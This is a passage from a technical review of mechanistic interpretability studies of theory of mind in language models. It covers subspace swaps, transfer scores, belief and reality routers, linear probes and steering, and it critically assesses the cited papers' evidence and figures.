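$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}(x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

This is the subspace exchange from the beginning of the report, with $RR^{\top}$ in place of $P$. The search takes little compute or data. In the companion paper, it took about 150 steps on roughly 160 to 240 examples. Most of the transfer tests in the two papers use eight directions out of the thousands available.

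### One swap and its score

The model completes the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue". In the donor run, Anna believes the cup is red. The search finds eight directions at the token that carries the answer. Copying the values along these directions from the donor run makes the model output "red", even though its input text is unchanged.

Some stories never state a character's belief, so the model has to infer it. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol thinks the cup is blue. To test whether stated and inferred beliefs share machinery, the researchers use the directions they learned on stated beliefs to swap values between two stories with inferred beliefs. If the belief the model attributes to Carol changes to the colour from the other story, the directions control both kinds of belief.

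The transfer score expresses how well this works. Let $f_{A \to B}$ be the share of answers that change as predicted when a subspace learned on $A$ acts on $B$, and $f_{\text{rand}}$ the share that change when a random subspace of the same size does the job. Then

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{f_{A \to B} - f_{\text{rand}}}{f_{A \to A} - f_{\text{rand}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the subspace does no better than a random one, and a score of 1 means that it controls the second kind of question as fully as the first. For example, if the subspace changes 100% of the answers to the first kind of question and 83% to the second, and a random subspace changes 37%, the score is 0.46/0.63, or 0.73. Subtracting the random subspace's result matters a great deal in some of these experiments. In one of the companion paper's tests, copying along a single random direction changed 58% of the answers.

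### Stated beliefs and inferred beliefs

In the base models, which have only learned to continue text, the belief paper reports scores between 0.74 and 0.97 for transfer between stated and inferred beliefs. Each score comes from 72 stories that the search had not used, and a random subspace changed none of the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was weaker in one direction after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The subspace from inferred beliefs still transferred to stated ones with a score of 0.89, but the subspace from stated beliefs scored only 0.47 on inferred ones. The researchers suggest that tuning enlarges the part of the representation that comes from inferring the belief. This can't be a general effect of tuning, since an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model showed nearly equal transfer in both directions.

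High scores do not require the two subspaces to be identical. About three of the eight directions in each subspace partly align with a direction in the other, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 (angles of roughly 54 to 58 degrees), where a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction. The remaining cosines are below 0.1. This alignment is only partial, but it is still much closer than that of two random subspaces in a space of several thousand dimensions.

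Inferred and stated beliefs depend on different parts of the text. When the researchers rewrote the story so that the observer saw the other painter, the inferred belief changed in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases in the three models tested. When they added a sentence about who could see what, stated beliefs stayed the same in every case in the two Qwen models and in 95% of cases in Mistral-7B. The belief paper concludes that a value can reach the same place either because the text supplies it directly or because the model derives it through the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues traced.

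The evidence for two routes is weaker than the percentages make it look, because any model that answers these questions correctly must show this pattern, whatever its internal mechanism. The rewriting shows that the answer depends on visibility, but the researchers did not locate a lookback in these models and leave that to later work.

They also tried stories in which the two sources conflict, the closest either paper comes to testing belief updating. The text first states a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone repaints the object. gpt-4o-mini gave the new colour in 91% of 80 cases when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour in 84% when the character did not. They examined only the model's answers, because OpenAI does not give researchers access to its activations.

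### A place for the value and a switch between belief and reality

A harder text includes two colours for one object: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it actually is. If the subspace for beliefs held something specific to belief, it should have little effect on the answer about the actual colour.

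In the paper's main results, a subspace learned on belief questions had 89% to 95% as much effect on answers about reality as on answers about belief, and the reverse also held. The lowest values came from OLMo-2-7B, where transfer in one direction reached 85%. The result held at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and when the researchers replaced colours with materials. They call this subspace a value slot because it holds the value whether that value comes from a belief or a fact.

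A simpler description is that the subspace encodes the colour word. The exchange is made at the token that carries the colour, and the answer to every test question is a colour. Directions that encoded only "blue" or "red" would change any answer that depends on that token, like the subspace for the word "box" in the story of the key. The same doubt applies to the transfer between stated and inferred beliefs, which uses the same slot.

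Geiger and colleagues found a case of this kind in their original paper. Their model judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word implies the second. Closer analysis showed that it encoded the identities of the two words and nothing about the relation between them.

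The more informative results in the belief paper concern how the model then chooses between blue and red. One test used a text that ends with "The cup is", which the model completes with the real colour, red. The donor text says what someone believes about another object in another colour, for example that Anna believes a bowl is green. The researchers copied a few learned directions from the donor text at the last token of the question. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than "green", as it would have if those directions carried a colour. Copying from a text about reality made the model answer questions about beliefs with the real colour. Both exchanges worked in 100% of cases in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, which never answered with the donor's colour.

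The researchers call such a subspace a router because it selects which stored value the model reports. A router is much better evidence than the value slot because the answer does not appear in the donor text, as in the "beer" result of Prakash and colleagues.

The router that switches the model to beliefs and the router that switches it to reality use different directions. With the wrong router, the exchange had at most 28% of the right router's effect, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo-2. The researchers had set a limit of 30% before they ran those two models. Ablation also pointed to separate directions. Removing the belief router's directions from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router's directions cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions, or the other router's, made almost no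 difference.

One check failed in the Qwen models because copying the belief signal into a question that was already about a belief partly disrupted the answers, when it should have changed nothing. The paper attributes this to donor texts that put the model into slightly unusual states. In Mistral, the check was uninformative because a random subspace scored about as well as the learned one.

Neither the slot nor the router binds a belief to a particular person. The slot holds a colour, and the router selects between what someone believes and what is true. Anna is the only believer in the main router texts, so a router that represented "believed by somebody" would pass the same tests as one that represented "believed by Anna". Distinguishing the two would require a text in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is really red. A swap that turned a question about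 Anna into one about Ben would then have to transfer whose belief is in question, as well as the fact that the question is about a belief. Neither paper reports a swap between two people who disagree about the same object.

### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

People also have to distinguish a flower's real colour from its colour in a painting, or its colour now from its colour last week. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that all such contexts are "mental spaces" that a reader opens and fills in the same way. Formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, treats belief, possibility, fiction and tense separately because different inferences are valid in each. The companion paper examines which account fits language models better.

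A typical text gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentions the cup again without specifying whether it is the real or the painted one. In other versions, the second colour is the one someone believes the cup has, the one it had yesterday, or the one it would have in a hypothetical situation. The researchers learned a subspace on one kind of context, such as the hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to the others. The three models have about 3 billion parameters each and come from unrelated families.

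| Model | Layer of the exchange | Layers whose heads write the colours to the output | Answers changed in other contexts | Transfer score, with range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34 of 36 | 31–33 | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 19 of 32 | 16–20 | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 13 of 22 | 19–21 | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Random subspaces of the same size changed 28% to 38% of the answers. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance that a score of 0.7 or more would count as one mechanism. All three averages are at least 0.7, but in Qwen and Falcon3 the range over repeated runs extends below 0.7. A subspace learned on texts about the past also changed 81% to 90% of the answers in texts about the future, compared with 27% to 33% for a random one. Subspaces learned on paintings transferred less well than the rest.

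Transfer between belief and the hypothetical contexts was slightly higher than transfer between unrelated contexts generally. If a model had a record reserved for agents, transfer to and from belief should have been lower, since belief is the only one of these contexts that depends on what is in a person's mind. The result therefore favours a general mechanism over one used only for minds, though how strongly depends on what information the exchange carried.

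The exchange may have carried the colour itself. The belief paper's router test ruled this out by using a donor text with a different colour from the one expected in the answer. The companion paper reports the same check for paintings and for contexts placed inside other contexts, but not for the transfers between kinds of context. The layers in the table also matter, because in Qwen the exchange comes just after the heads that write the colours to the output, where the answer may already be nearly determined. In Pythia the exchange falls among those heads. It comes clearly before them only in Falcon3, which has the lowest score of the three, although 0.71 is still far above what a random subspace achieves.

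The models' small size is a further problem. The belief paper tested the same three on stories like the one about Carol and found that none could reliably infer a character's belief from what the character saw. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the observer saw the first painter or the last. Pythia-2.8b favoured the last colour mentioned, and Falcon3-3B was erratic. The belief paper therefore ran its own interventions on models with at least 7 billion parameters. Four worked examples in the prompt removed the effect of order in a 3-billion-parameter model, so the ability may be present but hard to elicit. The same examples did not help that model distinguish a belief from a conflicting reality. The transfers in the table therefore concern beliefs stated in the text, in models that handle belief poorly, and they provide little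 evidence about how a capable model reasons about minds.

Part of the companion paper does use larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers repeated the comparison of stated and inferred values for two other contexts. In the inferred versions, the reader must work out which condition holds in one context and which of two sources a painting shows in the other.

| Context | Learned on stated values, tried on inferred | Learned on inferred values, tried on stated |
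|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hypothetical | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The hypothetical's uneven scores became even in Mistral-Small-24B, so the imbalance probably comes from the model rather than the context. Directions learned on inferred beliefs controlled the inferred colours of paintings almost completely (0.996). Directions learned on stated values, by contrast, worked about equally well on stated and inferred values in other contexts. This suggests that inferring what Carol believes and inferring what a painting shows leave similar traces in the network, beyond the colour that both produce. However, the evidence comes from one model and from the value slot, where all the answers are again colours.

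### One router or several

A network could have both the separate routers for belief and reality described in the belief paper and the single router described in the companion paper, which serves belief, paintings, hypotheticals and the past. The findings seem to conflict, but the companion paper attributes the difference to the comparisons each paper makes. Its shared router switches the model from reality to any kind of alternative, while the belief paper's separate routers switch the model in opposite directions, one away from reality and one back to it.

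This reconciliation makes the shared router a less impressive finding. Each text in the main transfer test has a real colour and one alternative. A signal that meant only "not the real one" would pick out the right colour every time, and would transfer perfectly from beliefs to paintings without marking anything as a belief or a painting. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the routers for two alternatives, such as a belief and a painting, separate when both alternatives compete in one text.

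Their experiments with nested contexts come closest, and there the machinery is only partly shared. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" gives Alice a past belief as well as a present one, so the model must choose between two beliefs as well as between belief and reality. The value slot transferred between the two beliefs at 0.90 or better, but the routers did not transfer. Each router switched the model to its own belief in every case and had no effect on the other. Paintings of photographs, photographs of paintings and paintings inside a belief gave almost the same result.

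Nested belief follows this pattern. In one of the belief paper's texts, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace learned on simple beliefs moved answers about nested beliefs at 0.90 of its range, and a subspace learned on nested beliefs transferred completely to simple ones. Studying the router required texts with three different colours, in which Anna is wrong about what Ben thinks. Only Qwen2.5-14B handled these texts well enough. In that model, the router for each kind of belief again had no effect on questions about the other.

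A separate router makes sense when a signal for "not the real one" no longer picks out a single answer. In the three-colour texts, both Ben's belief and Anna's idea of it differ from reality, so the model needs a finer signal to choose between them. But the search may exaggerate the separation. Learning to tell past beliefs from present ones requires finding only what distinguishes them, not what they share. The companion paper acknowledges this about its nested contexts, and leaves open whether the router for "used to believe" combines a part for belief with a part for the past. Even a complete failure to transfer therefore doesn't rule out a shared belief signal that the search left out.

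The evidence does not yet show that a model needs new machinery for every level of nesting. The result on nested beliefs comes from one model, and whether a model can answer such questions depends heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B got 9% of them right before instruction tuning and 94% after, but the untuned model reached 100% when the prompt walked it through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it.

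### A belief and an outdated photograph

An outdated photograph is more like a false belief than a painting or a hypothetical is, since it too records a state of affairs that has since changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, compares outdated photographs with false beliefs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its matched prompts vary what an agent believes, the current state of the world, and the correct answer, so that the three do not always vary together.

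Sahin identifies a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation still matches the world. In the story of the key, they would respond to the mismatch between the drawer, where Anna thinks the key is, and the box, where it now is. Interventions showed that the same heads matter when the earlier representation is a photograph, although that story contains no agent. A different group of heads in later layers retrieves the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting outdated representations.

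The photograph is a better comparison than most of those in the companion paper. It matches the false belief in structure and in the kind of answer, but involves no mind. The model is also large enough to pass such tests. Saxe and Kanwisher used the same comparison to find brain regions that respond more to beliefs than to photographs, but in this model it suggests the opposite.

The conclusion still needs effect sizes, which the thesis abstract does not give. The heads might matter in both conditions but far more in one. The conclusion is also about attention heads, and the two conditions could share heads without sharing a subspace. Detecting a mismatch is only part of the task. If one character left before the key moved and another left after, the model would also have to record whose representation is out of date, which requires some link to the person.

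These heads and the routers may well be parts of one process. Both are involved in choosing between the current version of the facts and an earlier or alternative one, and both are separate from the step that supplies the answer word. Nobody has yet run the two methods on the same stories in the same model. A simple test would be to remove the router's directions and record what Sahin's heads then do.

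### Whether the search could fit anything

A method that learns its own intervention may succeed because it is good at learning, even if the model does not work as the researchers suppose. To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can appear to implement any algorithm.

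They also show this in practice on a standard task, in which a model reads that Mary and John went to the shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to answer "Mary". With a flexible enough map, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of exchanges, though such models have learned nothing and cannot do the task. The smallest trained Pythia models, which also can't do the task, could be matched as well. Models that had trained longer could be matched with simpler maps, which suggests that simple maps do pick up something real.

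The theorem does not apply to distributed alignment search in its usual form. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem disappears when the map is linear, and both of the 2026 papers use a linear map with at most a few directions. However, the method may miss anything that a model stores non-linearly, so a transfer may fail because the shared part does not lie in any linear subspace.

Steele, Wen and Han add their own controls. They test on items not used in the search, subtract what a random subspace achieves, and point to results that an overfitted subspace would be unlikely to produce, such as the failure of each router to perform the other's function. The random subspace is a weak baseline because it is untrained. A stricter comparison would run the same search on a network with random weights and measure how well the resulting subspace performs. The new items also use the same few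 sentence patterns as the old ones, with different names, objects and colours. The belief paper acknowledges this and describes its experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism rather than broad benchmarks.

Another risk, even with linear maps, is that an exchange works by pushing the model into directions that affect the output but play no part in its normal operation. The ablations in the belief paper are evidence against this for the routers, because removing the directions from an undisturbed run destroyed the answers. The papers report no such ablation for the value slot or for the router that the companion paper finds across contexts.

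### Beyond questions with the same kind of answer

A transfer test is more demanding when the second question has a different kind of answer. The companion paper contains one such test, though it is not about minds. The prompt gives a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben, and the question is either what colour an object is or who receives it. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace learned on the colour question always changed the reported colour and never changed the recipient. A subspace learned on the recipient question always changed the recipient, but also changed the colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

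A subspace can control which colour a model reports without controlling what the model infers from that colour. The high transfer scores are therefore not good evidence that the model uses a single mechanism for all reasoning about a belief. An exchange might change the model's answer about what colour Carol thinks it is, but not its answers about whether she is mistaken or what she will do next.

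No known transfer test includes intention reading or knowledge attribution. The existing tests use questions about what a character believes, in cases where the text either states the belief or describes who saw what. Perspective taking enters only as a premise, because none of the questions are about who saw what.

Two other kinds of study are broader but answer a different question. Tsvilodub and colleagues include seven categories of theory of mind, but they disable units rather than exchange subspaces. *XToM* (2025) measures transfer by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. Fine-tuning three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either of two theory-of-mind datasets improved their accuracy by roughly 10% to 50%, and training on both gave the most consistent results across languages. These gains may come from learning what the questions look like, and because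 fine-tuning changes the weights, they do not show what machinery the original model shared between tasks.

Researchers could easily extend the swap to knowledge by applying the directions that change Carol's belief to a story that ends with the question of whether she knows the cup's real colour. For intentions, they would need two stories with the same events but different goals. In one, Ben moves the key so that Anna won't find it, and in the other he moves it because the drawer is broken. They could then learn a subspace that exchanges his two goals and test it on questions about what he believes.

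## What probes can read about characters' mental states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. It does not change the model's computation, so it gives weaker evidence than exchanging activations does. But probes take little compute to train, so researchers can train thousands of them and test each one on a task it was not trained on. If a probe trained to read what Anna believes could also read what she wants, the two kinds of information would probably have a common format.

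### How a linear probe works

Suppose the question is whether a vector $x$ in the model holds the information that Anna saw the key move. A researcher collects this vector from many stories, some in which she saw it and some in which she didn't, and fits a weight for every number in the vector. The probe then gives the probability that she saw it as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

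The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. The farther $x$ lies along this direction, the higher the probability, and $b$ sets where the probability passes one half. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories.

A high probe score means that a simple classifier can decode the information, but the model may not use it. A vector can keep traces of much of the earlier text, and later layers may ignore most of them. To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations, for example by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to them while the model answers.

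A probe can also pick up the answer from patterns unrelated to the question, especially when it has thousands of weights and few examples. Control tasks check for this. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with the labels shuffled at random. Shuffling leaves nothing real to learn, so a probe that still scores well must be relying on accidental patterns.

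This control doesn't rule out every shortcut. If the stories in which Anna saw the key move were longer, a probe could score well by detecting story length. Shuffling the labels would also break their link with length, so the probe would still pass the control.

### The protagonist and the all-knowing reader

Later probing studies of belief build on Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who used Mistral-7B-Instruct and stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The prompt contains no question and ends with a statement about the milk. Each statement has two labels, one for Noor's perspective and one for a reader who knows everything.

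| Noor | Statement | True for Noor | True in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Doesn't see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Doesn't see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each label on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Far more heads carried the label for the all-knowing reader than carried Noor's, though the researchers do not give counts. Probes for the reader's label worked on many heads, in all but the initial layers. The ten best were in layers 13 to 15 and were 97% to 98% accurate. Probes for Noor's label were at chance on most heads. The ten best were all in layer 10 and were 76.5% to 78.3% accurate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

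The lower scores are more interesting. Noor's label depends on both what she saw and which milk the statement names, and neither fact helps predict it alone. A linear probe can only add up evidence, so if a vector held the two facts separately, the probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The best heads exceed this by a small but statistically reliable margin. The best one also does about equally well when Noor sees the swap (81%) and when she doesn't (76%), whereas getting three rows right would mean 100% in one case and 50% in the other. The model has therefore probably combined the two facts to some extent, even though nobody has asked it about Noor.

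A probe could predict the all-knowing reader's label well from the tone of the statement alone. The swap happens in every story, so the statement that names the new state is always the true one. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the new state is nearly always the worse one, such as crushed tomatoes, damaged coral or an empty oyster. Showing the model the statements without the stories would test whether tone is enough. Zhu and colleagues treat this label as the model's own belief, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the models seem to represent a distinction between self and other. The near-perfect scores are weak support for that conclusion unless tone can be ruled out as the explanation.

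Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to pick the right row from the table's four. Probes on the best heads were right 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A probe with one output per row can identify each row from two facts that the model represents separately, so this result does not require the model to have combined them.

### Steering along the probe directions

The researchers then pushed the outputs of the most informative heads (16 of them in Mistral) along directions that the probes had found:

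$$z_h \rightarrow z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\theta_h$ is the probe's direction, $\sigma_h$ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. The model now had to answer questions about what the protagonist believes.

| Direction of the push | Right when the belief is true | Right when the belief is false |
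|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "true in the story" | 84% | 49% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false in the story" | 85% | 66% |

The second row shows that information can be decodable without having much effect on the model's output. A probe can read the protagonist's belief along this direction, but pushing along it changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may outweigh the belief signal. Alternatively, later layers may not read this direction at all.

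The last row is the paper's main success, but the push could also have simply made the model treat every protagonist as unaware of the change. The direction points towards a case in which the protagonist missed the change, and treating every protagonist that way would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones, which is what happened. The share of stories that the model got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, but correcting a bias can also produce such a rise if the model has the right information and leans too far towards the present state of the world.

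### From one BigToM task to the others

BigToM has three tasks built on the same kind of story. In Forward Belief, the model is told what the protagonist saw and must infer the protagonist's belief. In Forward Action, it must predict what the protagonist will do next. In Backward Belief, it is told what the protagonist did and must infer the belief behind the action. Zhu and colleagues used the directions from Forward Belief to steer the model on the other two tasks. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on true beliefs, then on false beliefs.

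| Model and task | No steering | Random directions | The task's own directions | Forward Belief directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Forward Action | 92% / 30% | 93% / 31% | 88% / 41% | 90% / 40% |
| Mistral-7B, Backward Belief | 91% / 22% | 90% / 22% | 61% / 44% | 73% / 38% |
| DeepSeek-7B, Forward Action | 77% / 48% | 76% / 42% | 75% / 60% | 75% / 57% |
| DeepSeek-7B, Backward Belief | 64% / 50% | 65% / 47% | 54% / 66% | 57% / 57% |

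On false beliefs, the borrowed directions produced 44% to 91% of the gain from the task's own directions. The Forward Action result is stronger because the answer there is an action and accuracy on true beliefs hardly fell. On Backward Belief, accuracy on true beliefs fell about as much as accuracy on false beliefs rose, so the steering mostly moved the models from one answer to the other.

The share of stories the models answered correctly in both versions changed little. For Mistral, it rose from 26% to 33% on Forward Action and from 16% to 22% on Backward Belief. For DeepSeek, it rose from 31% to 37% on Forward Action but fell from 29% to 28% on Backward Belief, where random directions did better (32%). The Forward Belief test had 100 false-belief stories, so if the other tests were the same size, each gain was six or seven stories.

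Attention heads that were informative on one task tended to be informative on the others, and their directions were similar across tasks. On ToMi, a benchmark of short, formulaic stories about people who move objects between containers, the heads' accuracies correlated at 0.86 with those on BigToM. Steering with directions from BigToM raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions left it at 63.3%. Steering hardly changed scores on general tests of knowledge and grammar.

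Predicting a belief and predicting an action thus seem to draw on some of the same directions. But in all of these tests, the right answer depends on whether the protagonist missed a change. A signal to use the earlier state would therefore be enough to pass them all. Such a signal would resemble the router between belief and reality that Steele, Wen and Han found. It may not be specific to minds, since the tests include no outdated photographs. It also may not be tied to a particular person, since no test includes two people with different beliefs.

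### Model size, tuning and wording

Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the probing on 12 models, six from Meta's Llama-2 family and six from the Pythia family, and read the residual stream instead of single attention heads. The probes predicted the all-knowing reader's label easily in every model, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. Such high accuracy in such a small model adds to the suspicion that the statements themselves reveal this label.

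Probes could not read the protagonist's label until the middle layers, and they were more accurate on larger models. Accuracy reached around 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B, a gap the researchers attribute to Llama-2's much larger training set. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference in Llama-2-70B.

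Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, as any probe would when predicting shuffled labels on stories it has not trained on. In a more informative control, the researchers kept only the main directions of variation in the activations, which left the probe far fewer weights, and still recovered most of the accuracy.

Probes read the protagonist's label less accurately when the researchers inserted ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from another story. Accuracy also generally fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although they had expected this to help. Spelling out the protagonist's initial belief raised accuracy, while accuracy for the all-knowing reader's label stayed at about 95% or above throughout.

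To edit the activations, they computed a vector $v_l$ at layer $l$ as the average difference between the activations for wanted and unwanted answers:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a_l(p,c^+) - a_l(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is a story with its question, $c^+$ is the wanted answer and $c^-$ is the unwanted one. They computed the vectors using only the Forward Belief task, then added them to the model on all three tasks. The table gives the share of stories the model answered correctly in both versions, before and after the vectors were added.

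| Model | Forward Belief | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 35% → 66% | 37% → 55% | 33% → 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
| Llama-2-70B | 78% → 95% | 48% → 73% | 32% → 83% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56% → 89% | 52% → 60% | 52% → 80% |

These gains are much larger than those Zhu and colleagues found. They average 40 points on Backward Belief, where the answers are again beliefs, and 17 on Forward Action, where the answers are actions. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret each vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective, but the vectors might instead favour correct answers in general. They also raised accuracy on control stories, in which missing the event cannot give anyone a false belief because the event changes nothing relevant (for example, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte).

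The paper's three scores for Llama-2-13B with steering on Forward Belief cannot come from a single run. The model gets 85% of the true-belief versions right and 88% of the false-belief versions, so it would have to get at least 85 + 88 − 100 = 73% of the stories right in both versions, but the paper reports 66%. Perhaps the researchers chose the best steering strength for each score separately.

### Probes on models that watch videos

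*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take video as well as text. Its dataset, GridToM, shows two agents moving between three rooms, and an agent cannot see past a closed door. In LLaVA-Next-Video, linear probes on many attention heads from the middle layers onwards could separate correct from incorrect accounts of an agent's belief.

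Li and colleagues counted an example as correct only if both the perspective and the belief were right, so a head that passes may encode what the agent saw, what the agent believes, or both. Their results therefore can't show whether perspective taking and belief share heads, although the dataset could have, since it records exactly what each agent can see. Li and colleagues also had only 148 samples for training and validating probes on hundreds of heads, so some heads will have looked informative by luck.

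Steering raised the share of cases that LLaVA-Next-Video got right in both versions from 0.8% to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. For Qwen2-VL, the paper reports a rise from 23.6% to 31.2%. But its reported scores on the two versions separately after steering, 60.4% and 97.4%, would mean it got at least 57.8% of cases right in both, so these figures are also inconsistent.

### Transformers with a subspace for each agent

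None of these probes separates one character from another. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, though it uses small transformers trained on artificial sequences rather than stories. The sequences come from simple automata that have hidden internal states and respond to one another's outputs. To predict the next output, the transformer has to estimate which state each automaton is in.

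It could store one joint estimate for all the agents or a separate one for each. In one setup, $N$ agents pass messages along a chain, and each agent has nine possible states (counting its latest output). The two schemes then need

$$D_{\text{joint}} = 9^N - 1, \qquad D_{\text{separate}} = 8N$$

dimensions, or 59,048 against 40 for five agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that separate estimates lose nothing as long as the agents start out independent and the network sees all their outputs.

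The trained transformers did keep separate codes. In a system of two agents, linear probes recovered the estimate for each agent almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992) from its own subspace of the residual stream. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with one from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new estimate. Such edits worked poorly in some other systems. The best possible estimate no longer split neatly by agent when the researchers hid one agent's outputs, and the networks used more dimensions.

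A "belief" in this work is the network's own estimate of an agent's state, so it has no counterpart to Anna's false belief about the key. The agents also stay the same throughout training, which lets the network reserve a subspace for each. A language model has to process new characters in every story, so it cannot reserve a subspace for Anna and needs reusable labels, such as the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues traced. The result is also not specific to agents, since Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as agents in a feedback loop.

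### A matrix of probes across tasks

To compare the four social tasks directly, researchers could train a probe on each and test it on all the others. Let $M_{ij}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ of a probe trained on task $i$, and $c_j$ the accuracy of guessing. The transfer score works as it did for subspaces, except that it compares the borrowed probe with the one trained on task $j$ itself:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} - c_j}{M_{jj} - c_j}$$

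The numbers below are invented, to show how such a matrix would look. Guessing scores 50% throughout.

| Trained on ↓, tested on → | Knowledge | Intention | Perspective | Belief updating | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 90% | 56% | 86% | 78% | 60% |
| Intention | 58% | 70% | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Perspective | 84% | 55% | 95% | 74% | 62% |
| Belief updating | 80% | 58% | 72% | 85% | 59% |
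| Objects | 61% | 51% | 64% | 60% | 96% |

In this example, knowledge, perspective and belief form a group that excludes intention and objects. If the model used one record for agents, scores would be high only among the four social tasks. A general binding device would give high scores for objects too, and separate circuits would give them only on the diagonal. The same raw score can give a different $T$ in different columns. A belief probe that gets 58% on intention has $T = 0.40$, because even intention's own probe reaches only 70%. An intention probe that gets 58% on perspective has $T = 0.18$.

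Published work fills very little of this matrix. Zhu and colleagues compared directions between tasks and steered with them, but did not report how accurately a probe trained on one task works on another. Their probes, like those of Bortoletto and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, concern beliefs, and Bortoletto and colleagues leave desires, emotions and intentions to future work. One behavioural result suggests that belief may be unusual. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) compared the model's inferences in two settings and found that only its inferences about beliefs in one setting reliably predicted those in the other (a correlation of 0.78).

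High transfer can come from the way the tasks are written. If every task pairs a story with a statement that is right or wrong, a probe may learn to detect whether the statement is right, and it would then transfer to questions about geography too. The answer format can have the same effect. Before steering, Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three BigToM tasks. This suggests that its choices depended on something other than the story, such as the position of the options. Steering along probe directions moved all six scores on Forward Action and Backward Belief to exactly 54%. This is an improvement on two new tasks, but it need not involve beliefs. A better label for the matrix would be which of two characters a fact belongs to, in stories that share as few words as possible.

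Low transfer doesn't prove that the circuits are separate, either for probes or for interventions. Suppose a probe scores every "no" as −1 and every "yes" as +1 on its own task, and a change of subject adds 3 to every score on another task. The scores there are 2 and 4, so the probe predicts "yes" every time and gets 50%, although its direction still separates the two groups perfectly. Dai and colleagues found shifts of roughly this kind between texts on different subjects. Refitting only $b$ on the new task would reveal the problem. Transfer may also be low because the probe read the wrong layer or token. Ten random tokens are enough to lower a belief probe's accuracy within a single task, so we should expect some loss between two tasks with different wording, even if the model handles both in the same way.

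## Ablating units picked out by social stories

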